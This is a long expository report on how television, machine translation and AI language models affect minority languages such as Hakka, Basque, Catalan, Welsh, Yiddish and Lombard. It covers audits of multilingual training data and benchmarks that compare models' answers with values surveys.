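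If television did interrupt Hakka in the 1970s, much of the loss came 20 or 30 years later, when the children who had watched it became parents. This delay may be the most useful finding for thinking about AI. In 2003, about 16% of Hakka families said they did not teach the language to their children, and 51% of those said one reason was that they hardly spoke it themselves. By 2013 that share had risen to 62%. Taiwan has since dropped the old policy and founded a Hakka television channel, but even in the most heavily Hakka districts, only 20% of people born since 1990 speak the language fluently.

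### Why it is hard to single out one medium

A good test of television's effect on language use would compare similar communities at the same time, some with television and some without. Taiwan had such a split only briefly. A child born in 1975 was more likely than one born in 1955 to have a television, but also more likely to live in a city, to have a non-Hakka parent and to have parents who thought Mandarin would get them a better job. Researchers who compare generations therefore attribute to television the effects of any of these other differences they have not measured.

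Comparing families doesn't solve the problem either, because parents who already prefer Mandarin will probably watch more Mandarin television. Heavy viewing may therefore be a result of language shift as much as a cause. Where people live is also ambiguous evidence, because Wang and Peng knew each respondent's current district but not where the person grew up. Someone who moved to Taipei at 25 would have spent the years when people usually learn Hakka somewhere else.

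Accidental differences in reception can help separate television's effect on language from other influences. If a mountain delayed the signal to one valley by five years, its children would differ from those in the next valley mainly in their exposure to television. Economists have used such differences to study television's effect on voting. The same approach could work for language if a survey recorded where people spent their childhoods, but the Hakka surveys did not.

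### Dubbing in Basque, Catalan and Galician

Spain's regional public broadcasters tried the opposite of Taiwan's policy. Under Franco, state television had been almost entirely in Spanish, and audiences were used to foreign programmes dubbed into Spanish. After the regions gained self-government, the Basque channel ETB began broadcasting at the end of 1982, the Catalan channel TV3 in 1983 and the Galician channel TVG in 1985. They could not fill a schedule with their own productions, so they bought foreign ones and dubbed them. TV3 showed the American serial *Dallas* in Catalan from its early days. Around 1990 all three channels showed the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball* in their own languages, and many who were children then still remember it that way.

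In human dubbing, a translator writes a version of the script, an adapter reshapes the lines to fit the actors' mouths, and a linguist usually checks the language before voice actors record it. Dubbing into Basque therefore paid people to work out how a cowboy or a detective should talk in the language, which nobody had needed to decide before. It created jobs for adults working in Basque as well as programmes for children.

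The choice of which variety to use in dubbing favoured some speakers over others. TV3 based its dubbing on central Catalan, the variety of Barcelona and its surroundings. Most of its audience and its dubbing studios were there, and a consistent standard is easier for actors and learners. But children in Lleida, where people speak a western variety, heard nearly every foreign hero talk like someone from Barcelona. Critics also disagreed over how colloquial the dialogue should be, because everyday speech sounded natural but brought in Spanish words, while stricter Catalan sounded bookish. ETB relied heavily on standard Basque, which the Basque language academy had only begun to set in 1968 and which some older dialect speakers found strange.

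It is not known whether dubbing changed how children spoke. Eustat's figures for young bilinguals begin in 1991, eight years after the Basque broadcaster ETB went on air, so there are none from before Basque television for comparison. From 1991 to 2021, the share of young bilinguals who used Basque at least as much as Spanish barely moved. Television may have had no effect, or it may have helped to hold the rate steady while schools added hundreds of thousands of bilinguals from Spanish-speaking homes, who would be expected to use Basque less. ETB also opened a second channel, in Spanish, in 1986, so families could watch ETB without hearing much Basque.

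Habitual use of Catalan in Catalonia has been declining since 2003, according to Catalonia Today's *Regular use of Catalan drops to 32.6%*. The Catalan-language channel TV3 has been on air throughout, but this record can't show what would have happened without it.

### Icelandic children and English on screens

The most careful study of children and digital media comes from Iceland. Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson, who had warned that Icelanders might give up a language their devices did not understand, ran it with Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir, a fellow linguist. Between 2016 and 2019 their team surveyed a random sample of people aged 3 to 98 and interviewed 240 of them in depth, according to the project's *Final report* (MoLiCoDiLaCo, 2020).

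*Contact without Contact*, by Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues, reports the results for children aged 3 to 12. Parents of 724 children answered an online survey, and 106 of the children then came in for testing. Parents estimated how long their child spent on each activity on a typical day and in which language. The average child got about 90 minutes of English a day, nearly all of it listening or reading, and more than eight and a half hours of Icelandic. English made up about 14% of the average child's language input, but the share ranged from none to 52%.

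The children aged 3 to 9 took vocabulary tests in English and Icelandic, matching spoken words to pictures. Every additional 10 percentage points of English in a child's day was associated with an English score 3.2 to 6 points higher and had no detectable effect on the Icelandic score. According to their parents, children who heard more English did not hear less Icelandic. In the larger online survey, children who used phones and tablets more knew slightly fewer Icelandic words, whatever language they used the devices in, but the effect was small compared with that of their parents' education.

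These results are reassuring, with some qualifications. Parents' estimates of time are inexact, and those who report a lot of one thing may report a lot of everything. The team measured current exposure, not exposure over several years. Among the older children who took the picture tests, there were signs that a larger English vocabulary went with a smaller Icelandic one, which could be the start of a slow effect. MoLiCoDiLaCo also reports that children with a lot of English around them used the Icelandic subjunctive less. English seemed to speed up changes already under way in Icelandic, and the team found no clear case of English starting a new one.

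The project's findings about attitudes are more worrying. Teenagers aged 13 to 16 connected English with entertainment and foreign travel, and Icelandic with school assignments and correct usage. MacNamara's sister thought of Irish similarly when she asked whether it was really for talking. Icelandic teenagers do speak Icelandic, but a language that young people associate with being corrected is at a disadvantage.

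*Perceived threats to the future of Icelandic*, by Nowenstein and Sigurjónsdóttir, notes that public debate had assumed without scientific evidence that English on screens was damaging Icelandic, and reports that their project did not find extensive effects. This finding offers little reassurance about Basque or Hakka. An Icelandic child hears Icelandic at home, at school and in the shops, so 90 minutes of English is a small addition. A Hakka child in the 1970s heard Mandarin on television and from the teacher, perhaps Hokkien from the neighbours, and Hakka only from family.

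### Young Welsh speakers online

Welsh is closer to the Hakka case, because everyone who speaks it also speaks English. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people* (2025) surveyed 1,612 people aged 11 to 21 by questionnaire between February and April 2024, mostly through their schools and colleges. Over 40% called themselves fluent, and 21% had learned Welsh at home. The sample is large but not random, and four counties sent no responses.

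| Activity | All | Fluent speakers | Learned Welsh at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch television in Welsh | 27% | 42% | 61% |
| Text Welsh-speaking family and friends in Welsh at least half the time | 28% | | 76% |
| Use Welsh on WhatsApp at least half the time | 17% | 34% | 60% |
| Write online posts and other content in Welsh at least half the time | 17% | 32% | 48% |

Only 15% of all respondents watched videos or other online content in Welsh, while 27% watched television in Welsh. Wales has had a Welsh-language television channel, S4C, since 1982, and viewers only have to turn it on. One respondent complained that general content on the internet arrives in English and "you've got to search for the Welsh". Young people in the focus groups said they rarely watched live television, apart from sport, and talked instead about YouTube, Netflix and Disney. Families that move from broadcasting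 to streaming therefore leave a medium in which their government had secured a place for Welsh.

Streaming companies have added minority languages slowly, and often under pressure. When Disney+ opened in Iceland in 2020, it lacked Icelandic soundtracks, although Disney had been dubbing its films into Icelandic for years. The culture minister complained, and the company agreed to add them. Spain's audiovisual law of 2022 set a quota for works in Catalan, Basque and Galician, but only for services established in Spain. The quota does not cover Netflix, which runs its European service from the Netherlands, but Netflix has since added some titles in the three languages. In 2023 it also began streaming *Dal y Mellt*, a Welsh-language thriller first shown on S4C.

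Respondents who used English on social media said that it was easier, that their friends used it and that it reached more people. Some mentioned autocorrect. In group chats, one English speaker was often enough to switch the whole group to English, even when that person probably understood Welsh. One participant described posting in Welsh and letting others press the "translate" button, and another said they would post more in Welsh if the platforms' translations were reliable. The Commissioner regarded these as exceptions and found little sign that young people saw technology as a way to use more Welsh.

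The survey can't show that the internet has reduced the use of Welsh, because it has no earlier figures for comparison. Welsh speakers also turn to English away from screens. About 30% of those who learned Welsh at home said they spoke mainly or only English with their brothers and sisters.

Small changes in what is on offer might still matter. Only 6% of respondents used Welsh always or mainly in shops, banks and the like, but 18% said they probably would if it were easily available. 75% would not ask for a service in Welsh unless one was obviously available, mostly to avoid being a nuisance. People don't worry about being a nuisance to a machine, but they may well still use English if a chatbot opens in English and switches to Welsh only on request.

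### Who switches in Catalonia

Catalonia's official language survey, Departament de Política Lingüística and Idescat's *Enquesta d'usos lingüístics de la població 2023* (2026), is a better guide to which language bilingual people use with each other. It covered 8,682 people aged 15 and over between September 2023 and April 2024. Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan* (2025) reports the survey's finding that when people who can speak Catalan start a conversation in it and are answered in Spanish, 70% switch to Spanish and 13% continue in Catalan. Among people who habitually speak Catalan, 25% continue.

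The pattern is almost the same in reverse. When people who know both languages start in Spanish and get an answer in Catalan, 74% switch to Catalan. So bilingual Catalans switch mostly out of politeness, whichever language they start in. This favours Spanish because practically everybody in Catalonia can speak it, while 20% of people, about half of them born abroad, cannot speak Catalan and so never switch to it.

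Translation could help in conversations with that 20%. It would do little for the rest, because two bilingual people who settle on Spanish already understand each other. They would need a reason to stay in Catalan, and a translation app doesn't give them one. The same applies to the Welsh group chats.

The same survey adds weight to the suspicion that new arrivals account for part of the recent fall in the share of habitual Catalan speakers. The population grew between 2018 and 2023, and *Catalan gains more than 117,000 frequent speakers*, published by the European language diversity network NPLD, reports that the number of frequent speakers rose. The share of people who grew up with Catalan alone fell from 31.5% to 29.0%, but the share who grew up with both Catalan and Spanish doubled from 2.8% to 5.6%, so the combined share went from 34.3% to 34.6%. These figures don't yet show a collapse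 of Catalan in families, and anyone who blames Netflix for the fall in habitual use would have to account for that.

### Google Translate and the demand for languages

Machine translation has a longer record than chatbots, and economists have been better able to isolate its effect. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examines what happened in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010. The underlying paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, covers 695 local labour markets. In areas where people took up Google Translate more, employment of translators fell relative to other areas. To check that the app caused this, they used an instrumental variable, a source of differences in the app's use that should have no other connection with the job market. They also ran placebo tests, looking for the effect in places where it should not appear.

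Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Areas that relied more on machine translation also had fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, although the decline was smaller in IT and engineering.

The languages that Frey and Llanos-Paredes call foreign include Spanish and Chinese, which are also minority languages in the United States, where many families pass them on at home. Parents who hoped that Spanish would help their children find jobs now have a slightly weaker reason to insist on it, which counts as a fall in status in the competition model. However, the study measured employers' demand for language skills, not how much people use the languages, and families also keep a language to talk with grandparents and for its own sake.

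For Basque or Welsh the effect could be smaller, because many of the jobs that require these languages are in public services, where law and policy set the requirement. A Basque council could buy translation software instead of hiring Basque speakers, but it would have to decide to do so. Translation might also make English less useful to young Basque speakers, which could slightly increase their use of Basque.

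### How far television resembles AI

Television and AI systems both come into the home, reach small children and depend on decisions that people elsewhere make about which languages to support. In neither case does the technology itself determine the language. Taiwan, for example, restricted local languages on television, while the Basque government funded television in Basque.

ETB had to pay for translators, actors and studios for every hour it dubbed, so it had to choose a few programmes. Automatic dubbing could offer a Basque child nearly everything a Spanish child can watch, in Basque, which no public broadcaster could afford. It would also remove much of the human work that dubbing created, including that of the linguist who checked the quality of the Basque.

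Television is also one-way. A child can watch *Dragon Ball* in Catalan for years without saying a word of Catalan, but has to write or speak to use a chatbot. Research that Sigurjónsdóttir and colleagues cite suggests that children learn more English from interactive use, such as computer games, than from passive use. If so, conversation with an AI system could build a child's Welsh, or English, faster than television did. The Icelandic children of 2018 mostly took in English without speaking or writing it, so their results are a poor guide to children who chat with an AI system in English every evening.

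People also use AI for tasks that television could not do, such as writing a letter, explaining homework or replying to a cousin. Before AI, they often did these tasks themselves or asked a parent or teacher, frequently in the minority language. AI may therefore replace some of what families talked about, whereas television took up time in which they talked. None of the studies of television or English screens measured that kind of substitution, and the Hakka figures suggest that its full effect on a language might take a generation to appear.

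## Text audits: what is on the web and what models write in small languages

A developer who wants an AI system to write good Basque needs a great deal of Basque text, and usually gets it by copying web pages. Researchers have audited these collections and the text that trained models write. Few of the audits cover minority languages, so it matters which languages each one looked at.

### Which languages have models at all

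Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the AI models and datasets available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the website where developers most often share them. They counted what was on the site each December from 2020 to 2025. The count includes large language models and small systems that do one job, such as speech recognition.

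They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It averages the differences between all pairs of languages and divides the result by twice the overall average:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of models for language i, n is the number of languages and x̄ is the average number of models per language. G is 0 if every language has the same number of models, and close to 1 if one language has them all. G for incomes in South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world, is about 0.63.

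The Gini coefficient for AI resources was 0.910, about what it would be if 9% of languages shared all the resources equally and the other 91% had none. This understates the gap, because a model that lists a hundred languages counts once for each of them. When Occhini and colleagues kept only the models and datasets made for a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966.

They also ranked languages by their number of models. The number falls steadily until about rank 116 (Maithili, a language of India and Nepal), then much faster. On the fitted curves, a language at rank 100 has a little over half as many models as one at rank 50, but a language at rank 400 has under a third as many as one at rank 200. Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of states or international bodies. Occhini and colleagues interpret the break as the line between languages with institutional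 support and those without it.

Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explain only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. On average, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has some 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. North, Inari and South Saami, small languages spoken in Europe's far north, also have far more models than expected for their size. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's long-standing support for minority languages.

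That explanation fits the Saami languages, which have their own parliaments in Finland, Sweden and Norway and publicly funded language technology. It fits Breton less well, since France signed the European charter on minority languages in 1999 but never ratified it. Breton's count may be due more to volunteers, and to multilingual models that include it in a long list of languages. Wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern. Occhini and colleagues class every language in the United States and Australia except English as left behind. Developers' tastes also play some part. In 2013, Microsoft's translator offered Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when no system translated Somali or Igbo.

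Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not measure quality. A listing on Hugging Face shows that somebody worked on a language, but the result may be useless. They checked their findings against the benchmarks that researchers had published for each language, which were just as concentrated. Still, the gap in what people can do with AI could be smaller or larger than the gap in the count. English gained up to 50,000 models in one year, most of which add little to what English speakers already had, and one good multilingual model could do more for a small language than fifty bad ones.

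### What is in the files labelled Yiddish and Lombard

Even when a language has text on the web, that text may not be reliable. Google researchers built mC4, one of the best-known collections for training multilingual models, from web pages in 101 languages. About 144,000 of its pages are labelled Yiddish. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined where those pages came from. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic language versions of the same site, ran a second language-identification program, and checked hundreds of sites by hand.

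Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% looked like machine translations, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which shares an alphabet with Yiddish. Leaving out the Hebrew and some odd fragments, about four in ten of the Yiddish pages looked like machine translations. This matters for values as well as grammar, because a page machine-translated from English into Yiddish contains whatever the English page contained, and nobody in a Yiddish-speaking community chose to write it.

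Katz and colleagues then built a better collection, mostly from outside the ordinary web. It has 915 million words, roughly three times as many as are labelled Yiddish in mC4. Some 12,000 scanned books in the Yiddish Book Center's digital library supply 79% of them, and most of the rest come from two discussion forums. They used the collection to continue training an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, for about 207 hours on one processor. The resulting model did better than other open models of its size on a set of Yiddish tasks, and its Yiddish was less like German and less like a translation.

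The shortage of Yiddish text was partly due to where people had looked. Many minority languages have no comparable library of old books, and such books have their own slant. A model trained on this mixture of twentieth-century literature and present-day forums learns from writers who may not share many views.

Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers, is in a worse position. It is mainly spoken and has no agreed spelling. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, had a native speaker from Brescia grade 100 random examples from each of the main collections. The largest collection, from the translation project NLLB, has 8.7 million pairs of sentences in Lombard and English. Only one of the 100 examples from it was usable. With a sample that small, the true share of usable pairs could be anywhere from almost nothing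 to about 5%.

The European project HPLT, which builds very large text collections for training language models, has had native or fluent speakers inspect its files. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports the results for 22 languages. For most of them, about 3% of the documents or fewer were in the wrong language, but three small languages stood out.

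| Language | Collection | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Lombard | NLLB, paired with English | 1% usable |
| Lombard | CulturaX | 7% usable, the rest nearly all bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations |
| Lombard | HPLT 3.0 | 12% usable, much of the rest in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese |
| Lombard | Glot500 | 45% usable, with some car advertisements in Romanian |
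| Asturian | HPLT, earlier release | 31% in the wrong language |
| Scottish Gaelic | HPLT, earlier release | 11% in the wrong language |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | HPLT, earlier release | 7% in the wrong language |

*HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that the newer files for Asturian, a minority language of northern Spain, still often contain Spanish. A model trained on them would learn some Spanish as if it were Asturian.

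Inspectors agree much less about what counts as unnatural text, the category that includes obvious machine translation. Of two people who inspected the Czech files, one marked 34% of the documents as unnatural and the other marked 1%. Any single estimate of the share of bad translation on the web therefore depends on who judged the text. The Yiddish audit is less affected by this problem because it relied largely on web addresses.

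Small collections made by hand were far cleaner. One set of Lombard translations was 99% to 100% usable. Even there, the text was mostly in western Lombard, the variety of Milan and its surroundings. Signoroni and Rychlý found almost no real text in the eastern varieties of Brescia and Bergamo. Earlier auditors called this "representation washing", because a developer can truthfully list Lombard among its languages while having very little text in it.

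### Wikipedia in Greenlandic, Inuktitut and Swahili

Much of the text available in small languages comes from Wikipedia, which anybody can edit, even without speaking the language. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025) describes well-meaning outsiders who fill small editions with uncorrected machine translations.

Kenneth Wehr, a German who studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia. He deleted almost everything in it, because people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly every article. He later asked for the edition to be closed, and the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions agreed.

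For Inuktitut, a related language of Arctic Canada, the magazine did its own audit and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers who work on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These volunteers know their editions well, but their estimates were impressions rather than counts. Cleaning up bad pages may also lead them to overestimate how many there are.

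An older study suggests that much of this is recent. Hoenen and Rahn (2021), in *Migration of Small and Endangered Languages into the Wikipedia*, looked at Wikipedia editions that had fewer than 1,000 articles in March 2019, including the Inuktitut one. They found very few pages that they suspected were made by bots or by people trying out machine translation. One was a page about a Polish village in Ndonga, a language of Namibia and Angola, with only a title and two pictures. Their method would have missed many others, though, because they worked mainly from article titles, and a badly translated page can have a good title.

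The most systematic count covers larger languages. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compares how Wikipedia's language editions present the same topics, and checks 889 articles for signs of automatic origin. The check flagged an article if an editor had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if an account with a name ending in "bot" had created it, or if such accounts made up most of its recent editors. It flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% for Hindi and 7% or less for most European editions.

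A flagged page may still be good, since a careful editor can correct the translation tool's output. Swahili is also a large national language, so its rate may not apply to Greenlandic. The researchers had suspected that flagged pages would make the editions look more alike, but leaving them out hardly changed the measured differences in how the editions present religion.

Automatically produced Wikipedia articles are older than chatbots. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Swedish edition and the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, have millions of them. It also describes an Italian contributor who had 57 articles flagged as AI-written by one detection program, and who had explained in notes that they were translations from the French Wikipedia. AI-written text in one language can therefore reach others through translation, and a detection program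 cannot tell whether a text was generated in its language or translated into it.

### The feedback loop

The "doom spiral" in the magazine article's title is a loop in which bad machine translations become training data for later systems. For example, someone who speaks no Greenlandic might try to help the Greenlandic Wikipedia by putting an English article through a translation system that handles Greenlandic badly and publishing the result. A developer then trains a new system on a collection that includes the page, and the system learns the mistakes as if they were Greenlandic. When someone publishes a translation made with the new system, the next training collection is worse again.

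The early part of the loop is well documented. People publish faulty translations, and the pages end up in training collections. The Yiddish files in mC4 and the Lombard stubs in CulturaX are examples.

There is some evidence that these pages make models worse. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), researchers ran every non-English edition through the kind of filter developers normally use on messy web text. The filter removed a large share of the data, including bot-written articles, repeated templates and text in the wrong language. The researchers then trained language models on the filtered text and on the raw text, in three settings. The models trained on less but cleaner text mostly did as well or better, and the weakest editions gained the most. Faulty translation was only one of several problems the filter dealt with, so the experiment can't show how much harm it does by itself.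 The better Yiddish model can't show this either, since Katz and colleagues gave it both cleaner text and much more of it.

No study seems to have followed a minority language through two or more generations of systems and found that translations got worse because of earlier machine translations. Developers filter their data, and newer systems learn from other languages and use better methods, so they may translate well enough that new pages are better than the old ones. If so, the language's text could improve with each generation of systems trained on it.

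Greenlandic is unlikely to have such a good outcome while it has so little text online. Closing the Greenlandic edition stops new bad pages from appearing there, but it doesn't remove old ones from collections developers have already made.

### What repeated training does to rare words

In experiments, when researchers train each new model on text written by the previous one, the models eventually deteriorate. This is called model collapse. Vanmassenhove (2025) applies the idea to languages in *Losing our Tail, Again*. In any language a few words are very common and most are rare, and statisticians call the rare ones the tail. She worries that a language may keep its speakers and still lose much of its tail. According to her, Shumailov and colleagues found that improbable events are the first to disappear when models learn from their own output.

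This happens for two reasons. Suppose 90% of writers use one form of a word and 10% use another. A system that always picks the most likely form will use the first one every time, and a model trained on its output will never see the second. Picking words at random in proportion to their probability avoids this, but can still miss rare forms by chance. A form that turns up once in 100,000 words on average will be missing from about 37% of samples of that length, and a model trained on one of those samples cannot learn it.

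In their own machine translation experiments, Vanmassenhove and her colleagues found that systems translated the English word "president" into French as the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared from the output. The word is correct, and French has no other ordinary word for several presidents who are all women.

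Human learners also make a language more regular as they pass it on, as in the experiments Vanmassenhove discusses, where people learn an artificial language from each other in a chain. She argues that this creates structure that lets speakers say new things, whereas a model that drops rare forms only takes things away. The contrast is fair for *présidentes* but less clear for an irregular plural that children also get wrong.

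The stronger objection is that in the basic experiments each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, while developers usually keep their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models do not collapse in this way if developers keep the original human text and add the artificial text to it. Keeping the old text would protect Yiddish fairly well, since it has 12,000 scanned books, but Lombard has much less good text to keep.

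Vanmassenhove's position paper takes its examples from large languages. Its argument could well apply more strongly to small ones, because a larger share of words appear only once or twice in a smaller body of text. In Welsh, for example, the word for Cardiff is *Caerdydd*, but "in Cardiff" is *yng Nghaerdydd*. Many speakers already use a simpler version in conversation. If AI systems wrote the simpler version too, they might speed up a change already under way, much as English on screens seems to have done with the Icelandic subjunctive. No one appears to have tested whether AI systems have this effect.

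### Spanish in AI-written Catalan

One of the few direct tests of what models write in a minority language is in Catalan. Ara's *I have seen the professor* (2026) reports on a study led by Thomas Brochhagen at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. The team tested six models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on 160 sentences covering eight constructions in which people often hesitate over the preposition. In Spanish, "I have seen the professor" is *he visto al profesor*, where *al* combines the preposition *a* with the article *el*. Standard Catalan uses no preposition there, so the sentence is *he vist el professor*.

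According to Ara, multilingual models made Spanish-influenced mistakes in Catalan in 55% of cases and other mistakes in 4%. Models trained on a single language made mistakes in 27%. The gap suggests that learning Spanish makes a model's Catalan more like Spanish. The single-language rate is still high, presumably because those models learned from Catalan text by people who also speak Spanish and make the same mistakes.

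The sentences were chosen to be hard, so these figures are a poor guide to how many errors an ordinary AI-written email contains. They also concern prepositions, and a superfluous *a* doesn't change the values a sentence expresses. The study is better evidence on Cronin's worry that constant translation turns a small language into an imitation of the dominant one. An Irish translator could at least decide whether to carry over an English idiom, while someone who asks a chatbot for a letter in Catalan may not notice that there was a choice to make. Mireia Almena, one of the researchers, expects a greater effect on Catalan than on English or Spanish, because there is less Catalan online to outweigh what the models produce.

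Models can also give bad advice about a language's standard form. According to Ara's *Do you have questions about standard Catalan?*, Nicolau Dols, who heads the language section of the Catalan academy, asked ChatGPT about grammar and vocabulary and got answers with errors and false attributions. In an exchange about the right word for a cabin, ChatGPT relied on an old encyclopedic dictionary with no official standing. A learner who trusts such answers could replace correct Catalan with mistakes.

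Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, investigated why models do better in some languages. They used a wug test, named after a 1958 experiment in which children had to give the plural of the invented word "wug". Nobody can have memorised the answer, so a correct one shows that the speaker has a rule. They gave six models invented words in Catalan, Greek, Spanish and English, and compared the answers with those of people. The number of people who use a language predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. Four languages are few to support this conclusion, but it fits the pattern in the Catalan study. It also suggests that the problem with a small language is mostly a lack of data, which money can help fix, and Catalonia has spent more on this than most.

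Something similar happens between varieties of one large language. Models asked for the Portuguese of Portugal often drift into Brazilian Portuguese, which has many more speakers and far more text.

### The same favourite words in 34 languages

English readers have learned to recognise words such as "delve" and "crucial" as signs of AI writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, checked whether other languages have equivalents. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from news articles of 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, cut each one in half, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write an ending for the first half. Juzek then compared about the first twelve words of the model's endings with those of the journalists' endings.

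Each word's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the share of model endings that contained it to the share of human endings that did. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 human endings and 5,180 model endings, so the model used it over 300 times as often.

The model overused words for the same ideas in many languages. Verbs meaning to emphasise or highlight were among its 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance or priority in 20, and adjectives like "innovative" and "groundbreaking" in 18. Some of these languages are unrelated, so shared grammar can't be the reason. A likelier source is post-training, where answers that sound helpful and upbeat tend to get better ratings, and the model then carries the same habits into every language it writes.

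For each language, Juzek then counted the 20 words AI most overused in real news articles from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. On average they became 15.1% more common, while a comparison set of ordinary words became 4.5% less common. The AI words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The largest increases were in Romanian (88.9%) and German (70.8%).

It is hard to tell from this what journalists were doing. Some may have had AI write or translate their articles, and others may have picked up the words from reading AI text. The news had also changed, since the earlier articles date from the worst of the pandemic and the later ones from an AI boom, which produces many stories about innovation.

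None of the 34 languages is clearly a minority language in the way Welsh or Basque is. Icelandic is the smallest, and Tamil and Marathi are minority languages in India as a whole but dominant in their own states. The list leaves out Catalan, Galician and Irish. A minority-language newspaper with a small staff might well use AI more than a large one does, for instance to translate agency reports, so the effect there could be bigger.

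The findings bear more directly on values than the Catalan errors do. Calling something groundbreaking praises it for being new, and a Tamil or Kazakh journalist may have praised it for other reasons. Still, the frequency of a word doesn't show which values a text expresses, since an article can also emphasise the importance of tradition.

### When AI rewrites what people have written

Many people write a text themselves and have a model polish it. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of rewriting across more than 880,000 texts. The models mostly kept the content but made the styles of different writers more alike. The study is about English, so it measures the loss of variety within a dominant language.

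Gizmodo's *Researchers Say AI Is Homogenizing Human Expression and Thought* (2026) describes a broader worry that people who use models favouring certain perspectives come to adopt those perspectives. Text audits can't test this because they compare documents and don't follow the people who write them. Experiments in which people write with AI suggestions are a better test.

An audit of training text gives some idea of how a model might change text it rewrites in a small language. Eastern Lombard, for example, is almost absent from the available collections, so a model has mostly western Lombard and Italian to draw on. If someone in Brescia asked it to tidy up a message written in eastern Lombard to a cousin, the model would probably return it in one of those two, and the cousin, who has never had a standard spelling to go by, might take it for the correct way to write.

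## Benchmarks: whose values models express in different languages

Values have no standard like the one that makes it fairly simple to check AI-written Catalan for Spanish prepositions. To find out whose values a model expresses, researchers therefore mostly give it questions that pollsters have already put to thousands of people, and compare the answers. The closer the model's answers are to those of a group of people, the better its cultural alignment with that group.

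### From survey to test

Benchmarks usually take their questions from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in dozens of countries much the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the seventh wave, held between 2017 and 2022, had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries. They rated, for example, how important God was in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10.

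A researcher building a test first picks questions that are matters of opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used 144 in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. The researcher then puts each question into the language under test, preferably in the words that the survey's interviewers used. Next, the researcher asks the model the same question many times, because its word choice is partly random, and records the share of replies that goes to each option. Liu and colleagues instead had the models write out the percentages directly, which an earlier comparison had found more reliable. Finally, the researcher measures how far those shares are from the shares in a human group.

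In an invented example, 70% of people in a minority-language community say that grown-up children should live near their parents, compared with 30% of the surrounding majority population. When asked in the community's language, a model says yes 40% of the time, which is 30 points from the community's figure and 10 from the majority's. If it also says yes 40% of the time in the majority's language, the language has made no difference, and the community gets answers in its own language that are close to the majority's opinion.

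Many survey questions have several options in order, from "very important" to "not at all important", and a model that is one step out should lose less than a model that is three steps out. Liu and colleagues use a score that allows for this:

alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least shifting needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. If everyone in a country answered "very important" and the model always chose the next option out of four, W would be 1 and the score would be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. In the invented example, the model scores 0.7 with the community and 0.9 with the majority.

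*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) expresses the gap between the human and model answers as a percentage of the human answer, so gaps of the same size can give different errors. In its worked example, Kenyans interviewed in Swahili average 8 out of 10 and the model answers 4, an error of 50%. If the Kenyans had averaged 4 and the model had answered 8, the error would have been 100%.

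### Asking in another language

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published GlobalOpinionQA, an early test across many countries. They found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who spoke these languages.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight models, eight languages and ten countries, and found that the survey's own language usually did help, in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The gains were small, though. These are the average scores for the two countries they set out in most detail:

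| How Liu and colleagues asked | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| In English, telling the model to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| In Chinese or German | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| In Chinese or German, telling the model to answer as someone from the country | 0.859 | 0.877 |

On a yes-or-no question, changing the language would gain two or three percentage points. Telling the model in English whom to imitate gains almost exactly as much, so the language may work mainly as a hint about who is asking. In that case, a question in Welsh would hint at Wales only if the model had learned from text in which Welsh speakers express their own views. The hint would be much weaker for a model trained largely on machine-translated pages, as many pages labelled Yiddish are.

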